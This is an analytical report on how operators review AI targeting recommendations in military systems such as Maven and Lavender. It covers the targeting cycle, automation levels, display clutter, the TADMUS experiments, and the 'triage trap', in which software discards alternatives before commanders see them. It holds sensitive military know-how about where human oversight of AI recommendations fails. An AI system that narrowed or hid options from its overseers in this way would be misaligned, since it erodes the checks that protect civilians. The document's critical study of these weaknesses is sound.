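# Interfaces for operators who review algorithmic targeting recommendations

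## What the operator reviews, and on which systems

An AI decision-support system (AI-DSS) is software that analyses data and proposes or ranks options for a person to accept or reject. Armed forces use such systems in logistics, planning and medical care, and increasingly in targeting, the process of choosing what to attack and with which weapon. In targeting, a recommendation is a proposal to treat a person, object or place as a target, together with any supporting material shown on the screen. The operator is the analyst, officer or commander who must accept, reject or query it.

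Armed forces present the operator as the safeguard. In February 2024 the United States used Maven, its main targeting software, to help find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said that people double-checked the software's recommendations (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, 2024). The most direct measure of whether such checks work is the catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers reject, but public accounts of the systems now in use do not include one.

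### One recommendation, from sensor to strike

Suppose a drone films a lorry beside a warehouse. A computer-vision model, software trained to pick out objects in images, labels the lorry a possible missile launcher and draws a box around it. The first person to look is usually an imagery analyst, who at this point checks only whether the object matches the label. Before such software existed, analysts had to find the lorry themselves. In the published conversation *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a 2026 book on Maven, described five people who watched a screen of drone video all day and still missed a lot.

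In the next step, called fusion, analysts compare the detection with other intelligence, such as intercepted signals, radar returns and older satellite pictures. They are trying to establish whose lorry it is and what it is doing there, and the drone picture alone may not be enough to tell.

If the evidence seems to hold, a targeting specialist nominates the lorry as a target and assembles the case for it in an electronic target folder. According to Popular Science's *The Pentagon won't say why its targeting manual was released online*, staff must use the folder to show, with sources, that a building is, for example, an insurgent weapons cache and not a shop full of civilians. Two checks follow, which have their own chapter in the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's standards for target development. In vetting, intelligence agencies examine whether the intelligence supports the nomination. In validation,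 staff ask whether an attack would be lawful and serve the commander's aims.

Other staff check the location against a no-strike list of protected places, such as hospitals and schools, and estimate the harm a given weapon would do to people nearby. A military lawyer also advises. Joint targeting doctrine (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2018) covers how the no-strike list relates to the lists of approved targets. The no-strike list protects only places that someone has entered and whose entries are kept current, which is relevant to the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

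The United States now has fewer specialists in this kind of check. Stars and Stripes (2026) reports that the Pentagon's inspector general found officials had in effect been shutting down parts of the department's 2022 plan for preventing and responding to civilian harm. In a letter to the defence secretary, Crow and Warren, two Democratic members of Congress, cite the inspector general's finding that dedicated civilian-harm staff had left their posts across the department. The Intercept (2026) reports that the military meanwhile put more effort into using AI, including Maven, for both targeting and reducing civilian harm.

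The last reviewer before the strike is the commander with authority to approve it. Staff match the target to an aircraft, missile or gun, a firing unit carries out the attack, and analysts then examine the damage. Eunomia Journal, a publication for civil affairs soldiers, lists the official American version of this sequence as six steps:

1. End state and commander's objectives
2. Target development and prioritisation
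3. Capabilities analysis
4. Commander's decision and force assignment
5. Mission planning and force execution
6. Assessment

The cycle has no set time limit. Staff can spend months building a folder on a stationary headquarters, but they may have only minutes to answer the same questions about a dynamic target, meaning one that is moving or that nobody had selected in advance.

The "human in the loop" is several people, and most of them work well before the final approval. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence personnel perform 85 to 90 per cent of targeting work. How well this chain catches errors depends on whether each person assesses the recommendation independently. If three independent reviewers each catch half of the wrong recommendations that reach them, one error in eight gets past all three. If the second and third defer to the first, half of the errors get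 through, although the paperwork still shows three reviews.

### The Maven Smart System

The US system, the Maven Smart System, has the fullest public record. This software platform grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to apply computer vision to drone video. Google, an early partner, did not renew its contract after employees protested in 2018, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor. The best public description of the platform is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from CSIS, a Washington research institute whose staff reviewed unpublished Palantir documents. The platform reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS infers from Palantir's growth claims that it had roughly 80,000 a year later. By September 2026 every US combatant command was using it, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything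 app*.

The operator works on a map. At Central Command, the map drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since risen significantly. Computer-vision models search live satellite and drone imagery, and a yellow box appears around anything they label as a potential target. According to Nadibaidze and colleagues, blue boxes mark no-strike zones. The operator can confirm or correct the labels.

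In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects a detected target, and the software proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. The user compares these options by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike, and watches the result on a surveillance feed, all in the same window.

Seemingly minor details of how the software marked objects on video affected whether analysts used it at all. Manson gave Hendrix an example from an early deployment in Somalia (*Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, 2026). The model assessed each frame separately, so its markings flickered on and off as it found and lost the object. It also marked everything. The analysts found this distracting and soon stopped using the software. The team later sent someone who knew the analysts' work. One decision was whether to mark a person with a box or a solid blob, which could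 hide a weapon on the person's shoulder.

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are a later addition. CSIS describes tools that let users ask questions about documents they have uploaded and build assistants for particular tasks. A former Maven technology chief told Manson that such models can also look for patterns over time in thousands of detections, or help analysts develop courses of action. According to Manson, the language models speed up the steps after targets are found in the imagery; they do not find the targets themselves. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) worry that because these assistants accept any question in plain English, operators will ask questions that the assistants have never been tested on. They also worry that the conversational form encourages operators to treat the assistant as a companion.

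The case for Maven begins with the volume of surveillance data and the unconnected systems that held it. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, drones recorded more video than analysts could watch, and some of it was never reviewed. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who led Project Maven in its early years, said analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in March 2026 that work now done in Maven had been spread over "about eight or nine systems", with people moving detections between them by hand. People can make errors when they copy coordinates by hand, so putting the work in one place could make review better as well as faster.

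The most quoted figure comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which developed Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that the corps used about 20 people to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's time-critical targeting cell, which had more than 2,000 staff and which many regard as the most efficient in US military history.

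The result is impressive, but its bearing on review is limited. Scarlet Dragon is a training exercise that builds up from simulations to live fire at practice targets, and the general in charge judged progress by the efficiency of targeting. Comparing staff numbers does not show how many wrong recommendations each cell caught. The 2,000 people may have included many who only moved data and some who would have noticed a mistake. Army leaders also hoped to reach one thousand decisions an hour, counting both targets chosen and targets dismissed. If 20 people split those decisions equally and did nothing else, they would have 72 seconds for each one.

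Figures from the 2026 war with Iran raise the same difficulty. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. GZERO Media (2026) reports, from an interview with Manson, that language models raised the number of targets the system could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000. CSIS writes that Maven speeds up decisions without sacrificing rigour or the quality of judgement. There is good evidence for the speed, but CSIS offers no comparable measurement of rigour.

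### Gospel, Lavender and Delta

Israel's military has used two systems in Gaza that show reviewers different kinds of targets. The magazine +972, which published the main investigations in 2023 and 2024, reported that Gospel recommends buildings and other structures, while Lavender rates individuals by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. The Israeli military has denied using AI to identify militants and describes its systems as tools for analysts. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong, and attribute the outcomes to the confidence levels that commanders chose to accept.

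A rating of a person is harder to check than a box drawn around a lorry in an image, because the operator has to go back to the phone records, contacts and movements behind the score, if the interface makes them available. An earlier American example is Skynet, a National Security Agency programme that analysed phone metadata from Pakistan and gave high scores to people whose travel and calls resembled those of terrorist couriers.

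Ukraine's Delta is closer to a shared battle map. The defence ministry developed it with NATO partners, and the government formally adopted it in February 2023. It gives commanders maps and current information about enemy forces, which they combine with other intelligence to decide where and how to attack. Kahn and colleagues classify it, along with two Ukrainian artillery systems, GIS Arta and Kropyva, as decision support that offers algorithmic recommendations. Nadibaidze and colleagues are more cautious about the artillery systems, which some experts call traditional software. With Kropyva, a scout types an enemy position into a tablet and the application sends it to the nearest battery. Because a person proposed the target, a reviewer who doubts it can at least ask the scout.

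### What the public has seen of the screens

The descriptions above come almost entirely from demonstrations, interviews and company documents. The Pentagon and Palantir have published videos, Manson saw an unclassified demonstration at the 18th Airborne Corps, and Probasco's brief reproduces one screenshot from an army newsletter. These show the general layout and the order of steps, but they are a poor guide to what a particular operator sees, because Maven changes the interface according to the user's role and security clearance. Some of the videos also show planned features, such as Palantir's 2023 demonstration of a language-model assistant, which used an illustrative scenario.

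The operational detail is secret. Probasco, whose team interviewed users and watched a development exercise, leaves it out because the system is still in use. Nadibaidze and colleagues warn that outsiders cannot establish exactly which techniques a system contains or what part it played in a given strike. Manson's reporting suggests that even the companies that supply the tools cannot see their full use on classified networks. Manson also argues that outsiders could judge the vetting only if the military disclosed how long it spends on each decision and how many sources it uses to corroborate each target. Most findings about how people perform with these interfaces therefore have to come from replicas, simulations and civilian tasks.

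### Terms for what happens at the screen

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, define workload as the mental demand of a task relative to the capacity and time a person has for it. Reviewing ten recommendations an hour may be a light load for a rested analyst but a heavy one for an analyst who is also answering a radio.

Situation awareness is knowing what is present, what it means and what is likely to happen next. An analyst who has it knows that there is a lorry at the gate, that it delivers bread each morning, and that it will leave in ten minutes. An analyst who knows only that the software found a "vehicle" has just the first of these three kinds of knowledge.

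Reliance is behaviour, and it can differ from trust, which is an attitude. An officer may doubt a detection but approve it anyway because the target is about to move. The army artillery targeter in GZERO Media's report was sceptical of Maven at first but was won over, and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little insight into why it had flagged each target. The report describes heavy reliance on a fielded system, but it does not show whether the reliance was excessive, because nobody has said how many of the targets were wrong.

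Calibrated trust rises and falls with the system's reliability in the case at hand. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Maven's models had not been adapted to snow or tanks, so an analyst with calibrated trust would have trusted them less there than over the terrain they were trained on. Soldiers at Scarlet Dragon did something similar when they noticed that a change in the weather had made an algorithm perform worse and asked the developers to improve it.

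Kahn and colleagues divide automation bias, or over-reliance on a system, into two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, as when the analyst approves the "missile launcher" although the video shows a water tanker with its hose out. An error of omission is failing to act because the system gave no alert, as when the launcher is real but the analyst overlooks a family standing behind it because no box surrounds them. A test that only counts how often reviewers reject bad recommendations will miss errors of omission.

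Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, in which a person rejects a system's advice more often than its accuracy warrants. An analyst who sees one absurd detection and then dismisses sound ones for the rest of the week is showing it. The analysts in Somalia who abandoned the flickering software probably were not, because the software worked badly. Both terms describe a mismatch between how much a person relies on a system and how accurate it is, so diagnosing either requires knowing the system's accuracy as well as how often its advice is accepted.

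In a 1997 review that covers both over-reliance on automation and neglect of it, Parasuraman and Riley write that trust, workload and risk influence whether people use automation. They add that any one person's behaviour is hard to predict because these influences interact and individuals differ widely.

### How much of the work the machine does

"Automated targeting" can mean many arrangements. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens offered a standard way to distinguish them in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). They split a task into four functions, each of which a designer can automate to a different degree: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting.

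A ten-point scale describes the degree of automation, and it applies best to the decision function. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers a complete set of options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes within a limited time. At levels 7 to 10 it acts without asking, and the levels differ in whether it informs the person afterwards. At level 10 it ignores the person altogether.

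Public descriptions of Maven place target review on this scheme roughly as follows.

| Function | In target review | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Bringing sensor feeds onto one map | Almost entirely software |
| Analysis | Finding and labelling objects | Software first, then an analyst confirms or corrects |
| Decision | Whether to strike, and with what | Software ranks weapons; a commander decides |
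| Action | Sending the order and firing | A user gives the order; a unit carries it out |

According to Manson's reporting from 2023 and 2024, the people building Maven counted six points in their decision cycle where a human took part. Computers were replacing the human at three of these points, with a person kept on as supervisor at one. A commander still made the final decision to strike.

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo applied the model to army command systems that control several robotic vehicles. They proposed a high level of automation for gathering and analyzing information, and a separate, more cautious setting for decision-making. This is sensible as long as the person who decides can still see when the analysis is wrong, which is often the hard part in targeting. The label "missile launcher" is a product of analysis, but once everyone accepts it, much of the decision to strike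 follows from it.

Maven's level on the scale also differs between tasks on the same screen. When the operator chooses a weapon, Maven works at about level 3, with several ranked candidates to compare. When the operator judges what an object is, the published demonstrations show something nearer to level 4, with one box around the object, one label and no alternative label.

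## Clutter on the screen and alternatives left off it

Every targeting screen leaves out some information, and its designers have to decide how much. On a cluttered screen, an analyst checking a supposed missile launcher has to find the one useful picture of it among hundreds of symbols. The usual ways of reducing clutter remove information or make it fainter, so each can hide something the operator needs. If the supposed launcher is really a water tanker and the picture showing its hose is left off the screen, the analyst has only the label to go on.

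### What makes a screen cluttered

Clutter is displayed material whose amount or arrangement makes the needed information harder to find or read. Operators who complain that a screen is too busy may mean one of four things. There may be too many items, such as 300 boxes on one map. Items may overlap, so that the box around a lorry covers the person standing next to it. Different items may look alike, as when a doubtful detection and a solid one get the same yellow box. Or items may be irrelevant to the task. For example, a jet's fuel state helps the officer choosing a weapon but distracts the analyst identifying the lorry.

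Different kinds of clutter need different fixes. Removing half the symbols does not help if the two that matter still overlap, and changing the colour scheme does not help if most of the coloured items are irrelevant. Experience also matters, because a practised operator may quickly read a screen that confuses a newcomer.

### Measuring it

Some measures of clutter need only a picture of the screen. The best known, feature congestion, treats a display as cluttered if it would be hard to add a new item that stands out. A program calculates how much the colours, contrast and edge angles vary in each small area of the picture, by treating their values as a cloud of points and measuring its volume. The volume is small where everything is grey and horizontal, so a red diagonal mark would be obvious there. It grows as the colours and angles become more varied, until almost nothing new would stand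 out. Simpler measures calculate the share of pixels that lie on an edge, or estimate how much data it takes to encode the picture, since orderly, repetitive pictures compress well.

Researchers can also measure clutter by asking operators to rate how dense the display is, how much of it is redundant and how well the important items stand out. Workload scales, by contrast, cover how demanding the task was. On maps and navigation charts, clutter measures computed from the image predict people's ratings fairly well.

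Image-based measures of clutter don't account for relevance, so a screen gets the same score whether the operator is choosing a weapon or identifying a lorry. Operators' ratings can reflect the task, but they vary with experience. Neither method penalises a display for leaving information out. A blank screen would get an excellent clutter score, and an operator who never learned of a second vehicle would have no reason to lower the display's rating for omitting it.

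### How search time grows

Researchers can also measure how long people take to find things. In many laboratory tasks, search time rises roughly in a straight line with the number of items on display:

time = a + b × number of items

Here a is the time that does not depend on the number of items, such as the time to press a key, and b is the time each item adds. With illustrative values of a = 0.5 seconds and b = 0.04 seconds, a search among 50 items takes 0.5 + 0.04 × 50 = 2.5 seconds, and a search among 300 takes 0.5 + 0.04 × 300 = 12.5 seconds.

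The value of b depends on the display. If the target is the only red symbol among grey ones, b is close to zero and the number of grey symbols hardly matters. If the target resembles its neighbours, b is much larger. In classic experiments, b is also about twice as large when the target is missing, because a person has to check every item instead of stopping when they find the target, on average about halfway through. With b = 0.08, 300 items take 24.5 seconds.

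Operators reviewing recommendations often have to search for something that is not there, such as a no-strike marker near the target or a report that contradicts the label. The pace the US Army hopes to reach would allow 72 seconds per decision, and a 24.5-second search would take up about a third of that time.

Moacdieh and Sarter (2017), in *The Effects of Data Density, Display Organization, and Stress on Search Performance*, separated the effect of the number of items from the effect of their arrangement. They asked 20 engineering students to find a given icon in a mock graphics program. Crowded screens held 119 icons and sparse ones held between 38 and 45. Organised screens grouped the icons by function in labelled boxes, and disorganised screens scattered them at random. Crowding and disorder each made the students slower and less accurate. Extra icons added more search time on disorganised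 screens than on organised ones, so poor arrangement raises b in the formula.

The experiment also varied time pressure. In some trials the students heard a count from 1 to 20 and earned points for speed, with cash prizes for the top three. The students got faster under pressure and were no less accurate, although Moacdieh and Sarter had expected them to perform worse. This is at most mildly reassuring for target review, where the pressure lasts for hours and a mistake can kill someone.

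### Five remedies and what they cost

Filtering removes items from the screen. This shortens search time, but it also takes some judgements away from the operator. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) describes how a warship's crew assesses unknown aircraft. Crews generally regard an aircraft above 20,000 feet as no threat and one below 10,000 feet as a possible threat. Many aircraft fly between the two, and the crew has to weigh their altitude against other clues. With complete data a crew would use about twelve variables, and two or three are not enough to decide. A filter that hid everything above 15,000 feet would reduce clutter, but it would also hide some of the aircraft that most need a person's judgement. The operator could not tell whether an empty patch of sky had no aircraft in it or had been filtered.

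Grouping keeps the information but arranges or combines it. Putting related items together, as on the organised student screens, discards nothing, but merging them into one symbol is riskier. Radar operators already depend on merging. The radar produces a series of dots, and software estimates which dots belong to one aircraft and draws a single moving icon, called a track. Bung Tidblom and Jansson (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Situation Awareness for AEW&C Operators*, point out that a track shows more than a dot, including speed and past positions. But if the software joins dots from two aircraft, the operator sees only one aircraft. Similarly, a single symbol for a convoy of ten vehicles can hide an ambulance among them.

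Fading leaves every symbol in place and dims the less important ones. St John, Smallman and colleagues (2005), in *Heuristic Automation for Decluttering Tactical Displays*, tested this in a realistic simulation of naval air defence with 27 experienced US Navy users. An algorithm continuously rated each aircraft's threat and dimmed the symbols of the less threatening ones. Responses to threatening aircraft were 25 per cent more timely than with the ordinary display, and the gain was greatest for threats towards its edges. Twenty-five of the 27 users preferred the dimmed version.

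The dimming had very little effect on which aircraft users judged to be threats. They did not fully trust the algorithm and spot-checked its ratings. This is the best experimental result for any of the five remedies, but it depends on users spot-checking. If the algorithm dims 250 of 300 symbols and the threat is among the 50 bright ones, the formula gives 2.5 seconds instead of 12.5. If the threat is among the dimmed ones, a user who has stopped spot-checking may never check it.

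Detail on demand means showing a summary and keeping the rest a click away. In *Human Factors in the Design of Human–Machine Interfaces for Counter-Drone Systems*, Doroftei, De Cubber and Depreytere (2026) recommend three layers. The map, tracks and alerts stay visible. Camera views, radar panels and timelines open when the operator needs them, and logs and settings are in a deeper layer. Small cards that expand when the cursor passes over a track worked better than large pop-up windows, which covered neighbouring tracks.

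*Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control System* describes a simulated army map that showed how uncertain a target's identity was, either in a written label or through a dot that revealed this when the user hovered over it. The dot takes up less of the map, but users have to suspect that something is wrong before they look. If the summary is wrong but indicates high confidence, they may have no reason to look.

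Alert ranking determines which alerts interrupt the operator. Doroftei and colleagues favour combining severity with confidence, so that serious, well-supported warnings stand out and minor or doubtful ones are unobtrusive. They would also group alerts that arrive close together and limit repeats from the same track. However, this ranking may make a serious but doubtful warning unobtrusive too. A faint radar return that might be a drone carrying explosives is worth checking, but it will score low on confidence. Doroftei and colleagues also want the system to record why an operator dismissed an alert. That record would help investigators, but it would not cover alerts that were too unobtrusive for anyone to notice.

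### TADMUS: rearranging the data without filtering it

The US Navy tried a different approach in the 1990s with a programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), started after the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for an attacker. Hutchins and colleagues also cite the opposite error, in which the commander of the USS Stark judged an approaching aircraft harmless and did not engage it before it attacked the ship.

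*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes the display that the TADMUS programme produced. Its users were a ship's commanding officer and tactical action officer, who together decide how to respond to unknown aircraft and vessels. An earlier analysis had found that in 87 per cent of their exchanges about the situation, the officers matched what they saw to a pattern they already knew, and in another 12 per cent they built a story to explain the evidence.

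In tests with the existing equipment, officers confused tracks with similar numbers, such as 7003 and 7033. They forgot whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and attached past events to the wrong track. Some kept their first assessment of a threat through the whole scenario, whatever new information arrived.

The designers redrew the data already in the ship's systems, mostly as pictures instead of numbers, and chose not to filter it or process it heavily. One panel showed an aircraft from the side, with its past path, its altitude and the range of its weapons, so that nobody had to remember whether it was descending. Another showed the planned responses on a timeline. A row of summaries ranked the most urgent tracks. A panel called Basis for Assessment listed the evidence for and against the current view of a track, what was still unknown, and what the officer had to assume to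 accept that view.

Eight expert teams tried an early version in a simulator, each playing two scenarios with it beside their usual display and two with the usual display alone. The scenarios were peacekeeping missions with a great many tracks, some highly ambiguous, and little time for each. At set moments the researchers asked the officers which tracks mattered most and compared their answers with those of five independent experts.

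The teams identified significantly more of the critical tracks with the prototype at the early and middle checks. They did about the same with or without it at the late check, perhaps because the dangerous tracks had become obvious by then. With the prototype, they were also more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats, and they spent less time reading basic data to one another. They issued about as many warnings to approaching aircraft as before. Observers sampled the officers' activity once a minute and saw them attending to the prototype in 66 per cent of samples.

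The prototype was an extra screen, so the teams had more material in front of them and still did better. That fits the student experiment, where arrangement mattered as well as quantity. But Morrison and colleagues could not separate the effects of the individual panels, so the ranked list or the side view may account for most of the improvement. The results also mainly concern noticing threats and acting on them in time. The evidence that the display would prevent attacks on friendly or neutral aircraft comes from the officers' favourable opinions.

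Users' opinions of a display can be a poor guide to how well they use it. In *A Benchmark Usability Study of the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress Decision Support System*, Schmorrow (1998) tested the revised version on ordinary tasks such as finding a numbered track or removing unknown tracks from the map. The targets were 90 per cent successful completion and an average rating of at least "somewhat easy". The display missed both, but it met its target for satisfaction, and every participant enjoyed using it.

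### What comes from fielded screens

Very little of the evidence on clutter comes from AI-DSS that armed forces use for targeting. The clearest public example is the early Maven deployment in Somalia, where analysts gave up on software that marked everything and flickered, but this is a reporter's account of one episode, without measurements. The experiments described above used students or naval simulators. The naval experiments dealt with air defence, where the operator judges whether an approaching aircraft is about to attack, a narrower question than whether a building is a lawful target.

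Air defence offers some evidence from equipment in service. *Securing the Skies* (Oo, Dove and colleagues, 2025) examined the US Army's Forward Area Air Defense Command and Control system, which shows operators incoming rockets, mortar rounds and drones. The fielded interface scored 56.53 out of 100, and an experimental version with six changes scored 69.19. The changes included automatically opening the details of a dangerous track, showing how much ammunition was left, and turning urgent alerts from orange to red. The score combines measures such as time to a firing decision, number of clicks and operator satisfaction, using weights the researchers chose. It does not measure the effect of clutter separately, and nobody had tested the complete set of changes in the field.

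Doroftei and colleagues draw lessons from simulated and operational counter-drone systems and from trials with several manufacturers. They report that operators verified targets faster when a camera picture, a short history of the track and any radio identification appeared together. Selecting a track and pointing the camera at it with one click saved more time. A replay of the last 15 to 30 seconds helped operators catch near misses and recover tracks they had lost.

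These are credible observations from people who have watched many such systems. However, the paper does not name the systems or give effect sizes, so a reader cannot tell whether a feature saved half a second or half a minute. Most of the performance measures it proposes are the times taken to acknowledge an alert, get a camera on the target, and reach a verdict. It also proposes measuring the false alarm rate, but not the number of real threats that operators wrongly dismissed.

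Work on surveillance aircraft and cockpits is at an earlier stage. Bung Tidblom and Jansson studied operators of airborne radar systems with the Swedish manufacturer Saab. They found seven kinds of difficulty with situation awareness among operators who guide fighter jets and six among those who manage the sensors. The ideas they considered most promising included tools to recognise formations, flag abnormal behaviour and show events on a timeline. These are design concepts whose effect on operators' errors has not been measured.

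*Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams* (Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich, 2026) proposes a cockpit screen for a fighter pilot who supervises several drones. It always shows the overall chance of mission success, separate figures for risk and for meeting the objectives, and a row of icons that stay grey until something goes wrong. Engine status, weapon performance and similar details open on request. Airline and drone pilots have done well with related displays in simulation. Fighter pilots helped design this one but have not yet evaluated it.

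### Does one merged screen reduce clutter?

Supporters of Maven can object that the worst clutter came from the eight or nine separate systems it replaced, and there is good evidence for this. Doroftei and colleagues found that spreading information over several windows needlessly added to operators' mental workload. The TADMUS officers' prototype was not linked to the ship's map, and they asked for a single display where they could select a track once. While the two remained separate, the prototype did not reduce the time that teams spent asking one another where a track was.

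Suppose six systems each hold 50 items and an operator needs three seconds to switch from one to the next. By the search formula, searching all six takes 6 × 2.5 seconds plus five switches, or 30 seconds, while searching one merged map of 300 items takes 12.5 seconds. But if the operator already knows which system holds the answer, searching its separate screen takes 2.5 seconds, and the merged map takes five times as long. Merging therefore helps most when the operator does not know where to look, or when the merged screen can be quickly filtered back to the smaller set. Maven's interface, which changes with the user's role, may do some of this filtering.

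Merging can also remove an accidental check. Two analysts working from separate databases may notice that one lists a building as a barracks and the other as a clinic. If the software resolves the conflict before drawing the map, both analysts see the same symbol, and nobody learns that the sources disagreed. This is a reason to mark conflicts between sources on the merged screen, though not to go back to separate systems.

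### The triage trap

The resolved conflict is a small case of a wider problem that Talbert (2026) describes in *The Triage Trap*, published that January in the online journal War on the Rocks. Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports US Special Operations Command, writes that sensors produce more candidates than people can check, so software ranks them and passes on the best. In the extreme case, a commander with aircraft short of fuel sees one highlighted building. The software has discarded other possible targets and other explanations of the same evidence before anyone looked at them, so the commander can only approve or reject the target on the screen.

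Talbert distinguishes the triage trap from automation bias. In standard automation bias, people can see the alternatives but give them too little weight, so training them to be sceptical may help. A sceptical commander in the triage trap still has nothing to compare the target with, because the alternatives are missing. The remedy therefore has to come before the commander reviews the target. Military doctrine should specify when a system must show competing hypotheses, alternative targets or its own uncertainty, even if that takes longer.

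The distinction is imperfect because automation bias also covers errors of omission, such as missing the family behind the launcher when no box surrounds them. The two cases differ in whether the operator could have found the missing information by looking. Better habits or more time might save a family that is visible in the video, but if the software has cropped the picture to the launcher, only a change in the display can help. Talbert's argument is strongest when the picture is cropped.

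Commanders didn't see every option before AI arrived either, because staff officers have always drawn up shortlists and analysts have always missed things. Talbert accepts that the failure is old and says that AI speeds it up. AI also changes it in two other ways. A commander can ask a staff officer what else was on the list, but can see what software rejected only if someone designed it to keep those options. And one flawed model can repeat the same omission at every headquarters that uses it, while human analysts tend to miss different things.

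The article's evidence is thin, and some of it fits its argument poorly. It cites the disputed reports of very short Lavender reviews, which, even if accurate, would show haste more directly than missing options. It also discusses the US Patriot missile crews who shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, but, as Talbert says, the contrary signs were visible and the crews gave them too little weight.

The most useful case is a training exercise, in which Talbert took part, where an AI system tracked people through a hotel's surveillance cameras. One man lowered his head, put on a simple disguise and left by a side exit. The system moved that camera's feed down its list, below higher-confidence matches from elsewhere. When another sensor suggested that the man had gone, an analyst rewound the footage and recognised him by his uneven walk.

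The software hid the right answer, as expected from the argument. The analyst could recover it only because the footage still existed, the analyst had access to it, and a separate sensor gave a reason to look. An adversary who learns what the software ranks highly can make recovery harder. Talbert cites reports of Chinese exercises in which decoy artillery drew strikes away from the real guns.

The mechanism is therefore plausible, and the conclusion follows almost by definition when operators cannot access the rejected material. Nobody has published how often this happens with fielded targeting systems. A commander's approval rate would not show it, because a commander who sees one plausible target will tend to approve it whether or not a better candidate was discarded.

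### Showing the alternatives

A designer who takes the argument seriously can choose among several displays, which expose different mistakes.

| The screen shows | The operator can catch | Still hidden |
|---|---|---|
| One target with one label | A label that the picture plainly contradicts | Other labels and other targets |
| Several ranked labels for one object | A close call, such as launcher or tanker | Objects the software never detected |
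| Evidence for and against a label | An assumption that nobody has checked | Evidence that no sensor collected |
| Several plans side by side | A poor trade between risk and success | Plans the software did not generate |
| Candidates the software rejected | A real target or a civilian wrongly filtered out | Objects the software never detected |

Ranked labels are usually cheap to produce, because an image classifier normally calculates a score for every label it knows and the screen simply shows the winner. Suppose it gives one lorry 46 per cent for "missile launcher" and 41 per cent for "water tanker", and gives another lorry 95 and 2. With one label each, both lorries look the same on the map. A second label tells the analyst which of them needs a closer look. (How far to trust such confidence scores is a separate question.)

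The extra labels take up space and slow the search. With the values used earlier, an operator takes 4.5 seconds to search a map with 100 detections and one label each. If each label counts as an item, adding two more to every detection brings the map to 300 items and the search to 12.5 seconds. One compromise is to show a second label only when the scores are close, and the others only when the operator clicks.

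In TADMUS, officers said that the Basis for Assessment panel, which listed the case for and against, helped substantially when the data conflicted and they had time to read it. In the test, though, they mostly used other panels, in the upper half of the screen, that supported quick judgements. Officers in a rush may therefore pay the least attention to the panel most likely to change their minds. Even officers who liked the ranking of tracks asked for a longer list and for the power to overrule the system's priorities.

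The main feature of the cockpit design by Ernst and colleagues is its side-by-side display of plans. In their example, eight drones are about to strike an airfield when a missile battery appears near the runway, which raises the current plan's risk and lowers its expected success. The software shows plans A and B next to the current one, with the same bars and icons for each, and the pilot can lay two plans over the map to see which drone goes where. The pilot can, for example, compare a plan that is more likely to succeed with one that loses fewer drones. But the same software generates both alternatives. If it has misidentified a civilian radar as a missile battery, both will avoid the same harmless building, and comparing them will not reveal the mistake. The display should also include calling off the strike as an alternative.

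Showing rejected candidates is the most direct way to address the triage trap, but they are probably the most laborious alternatives to review. Suppose the software discards 10,000 detections in a day, ten of which were real targets. An analyst who checks 200 of the rejects at random has about an 82 per cent chance of finding none of the ten. Checking those that only just missed the cut-off should find more, if the software's scores are reasonably accurate. Checking near misses would not have helped much in the hotel, where the system ranked the right camera low because the man had changed the features it relied on. The analyst found him because data from another sensor contradicted the ranking, so the screen should also show rejects when a separate source contradicts the rejection, however low their scores.

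## Workload, time pressure and long quiet periods

Reviewing rejected detections adds work for people who may already have more recommendations than they can examine. An armed force can raise the software's output by adding computers, but its capacity for review depends on how many trained people are on duty and how long each case takes. When recommendations come in faster than reviewers can check them, either a queue forms or each check gets shorter. Having too little to do is also a risk, because after hours in which every recommendation was sound, a reviewer may look less closely and approve one that is wrong.

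### More alerts than anyone can read

Language models reportedly let Maven process five times as many targets a day, but there are no reports of a matching increase in the number of people qualified to check those targets.

Cyber defence teams also receive more alerts than they can handle. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites figures from the security company Vectra AI that put the average at 4,484 alerts a day. Teams cannot deal with 67 per cent of these and report that 83 per cent are false alarms. Analysts learn which kinds of alert are usually harmless and stop paying attention to them. This saves time on most days, but it means they miss real threats that trigger the same kinds of alert.

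An officer who has to accept or reject every recommendation cannot ignore the surplus in the same way. The equivalent shortcut is to approve recommendations without checking them, which leaves a record that looks like a completed review.

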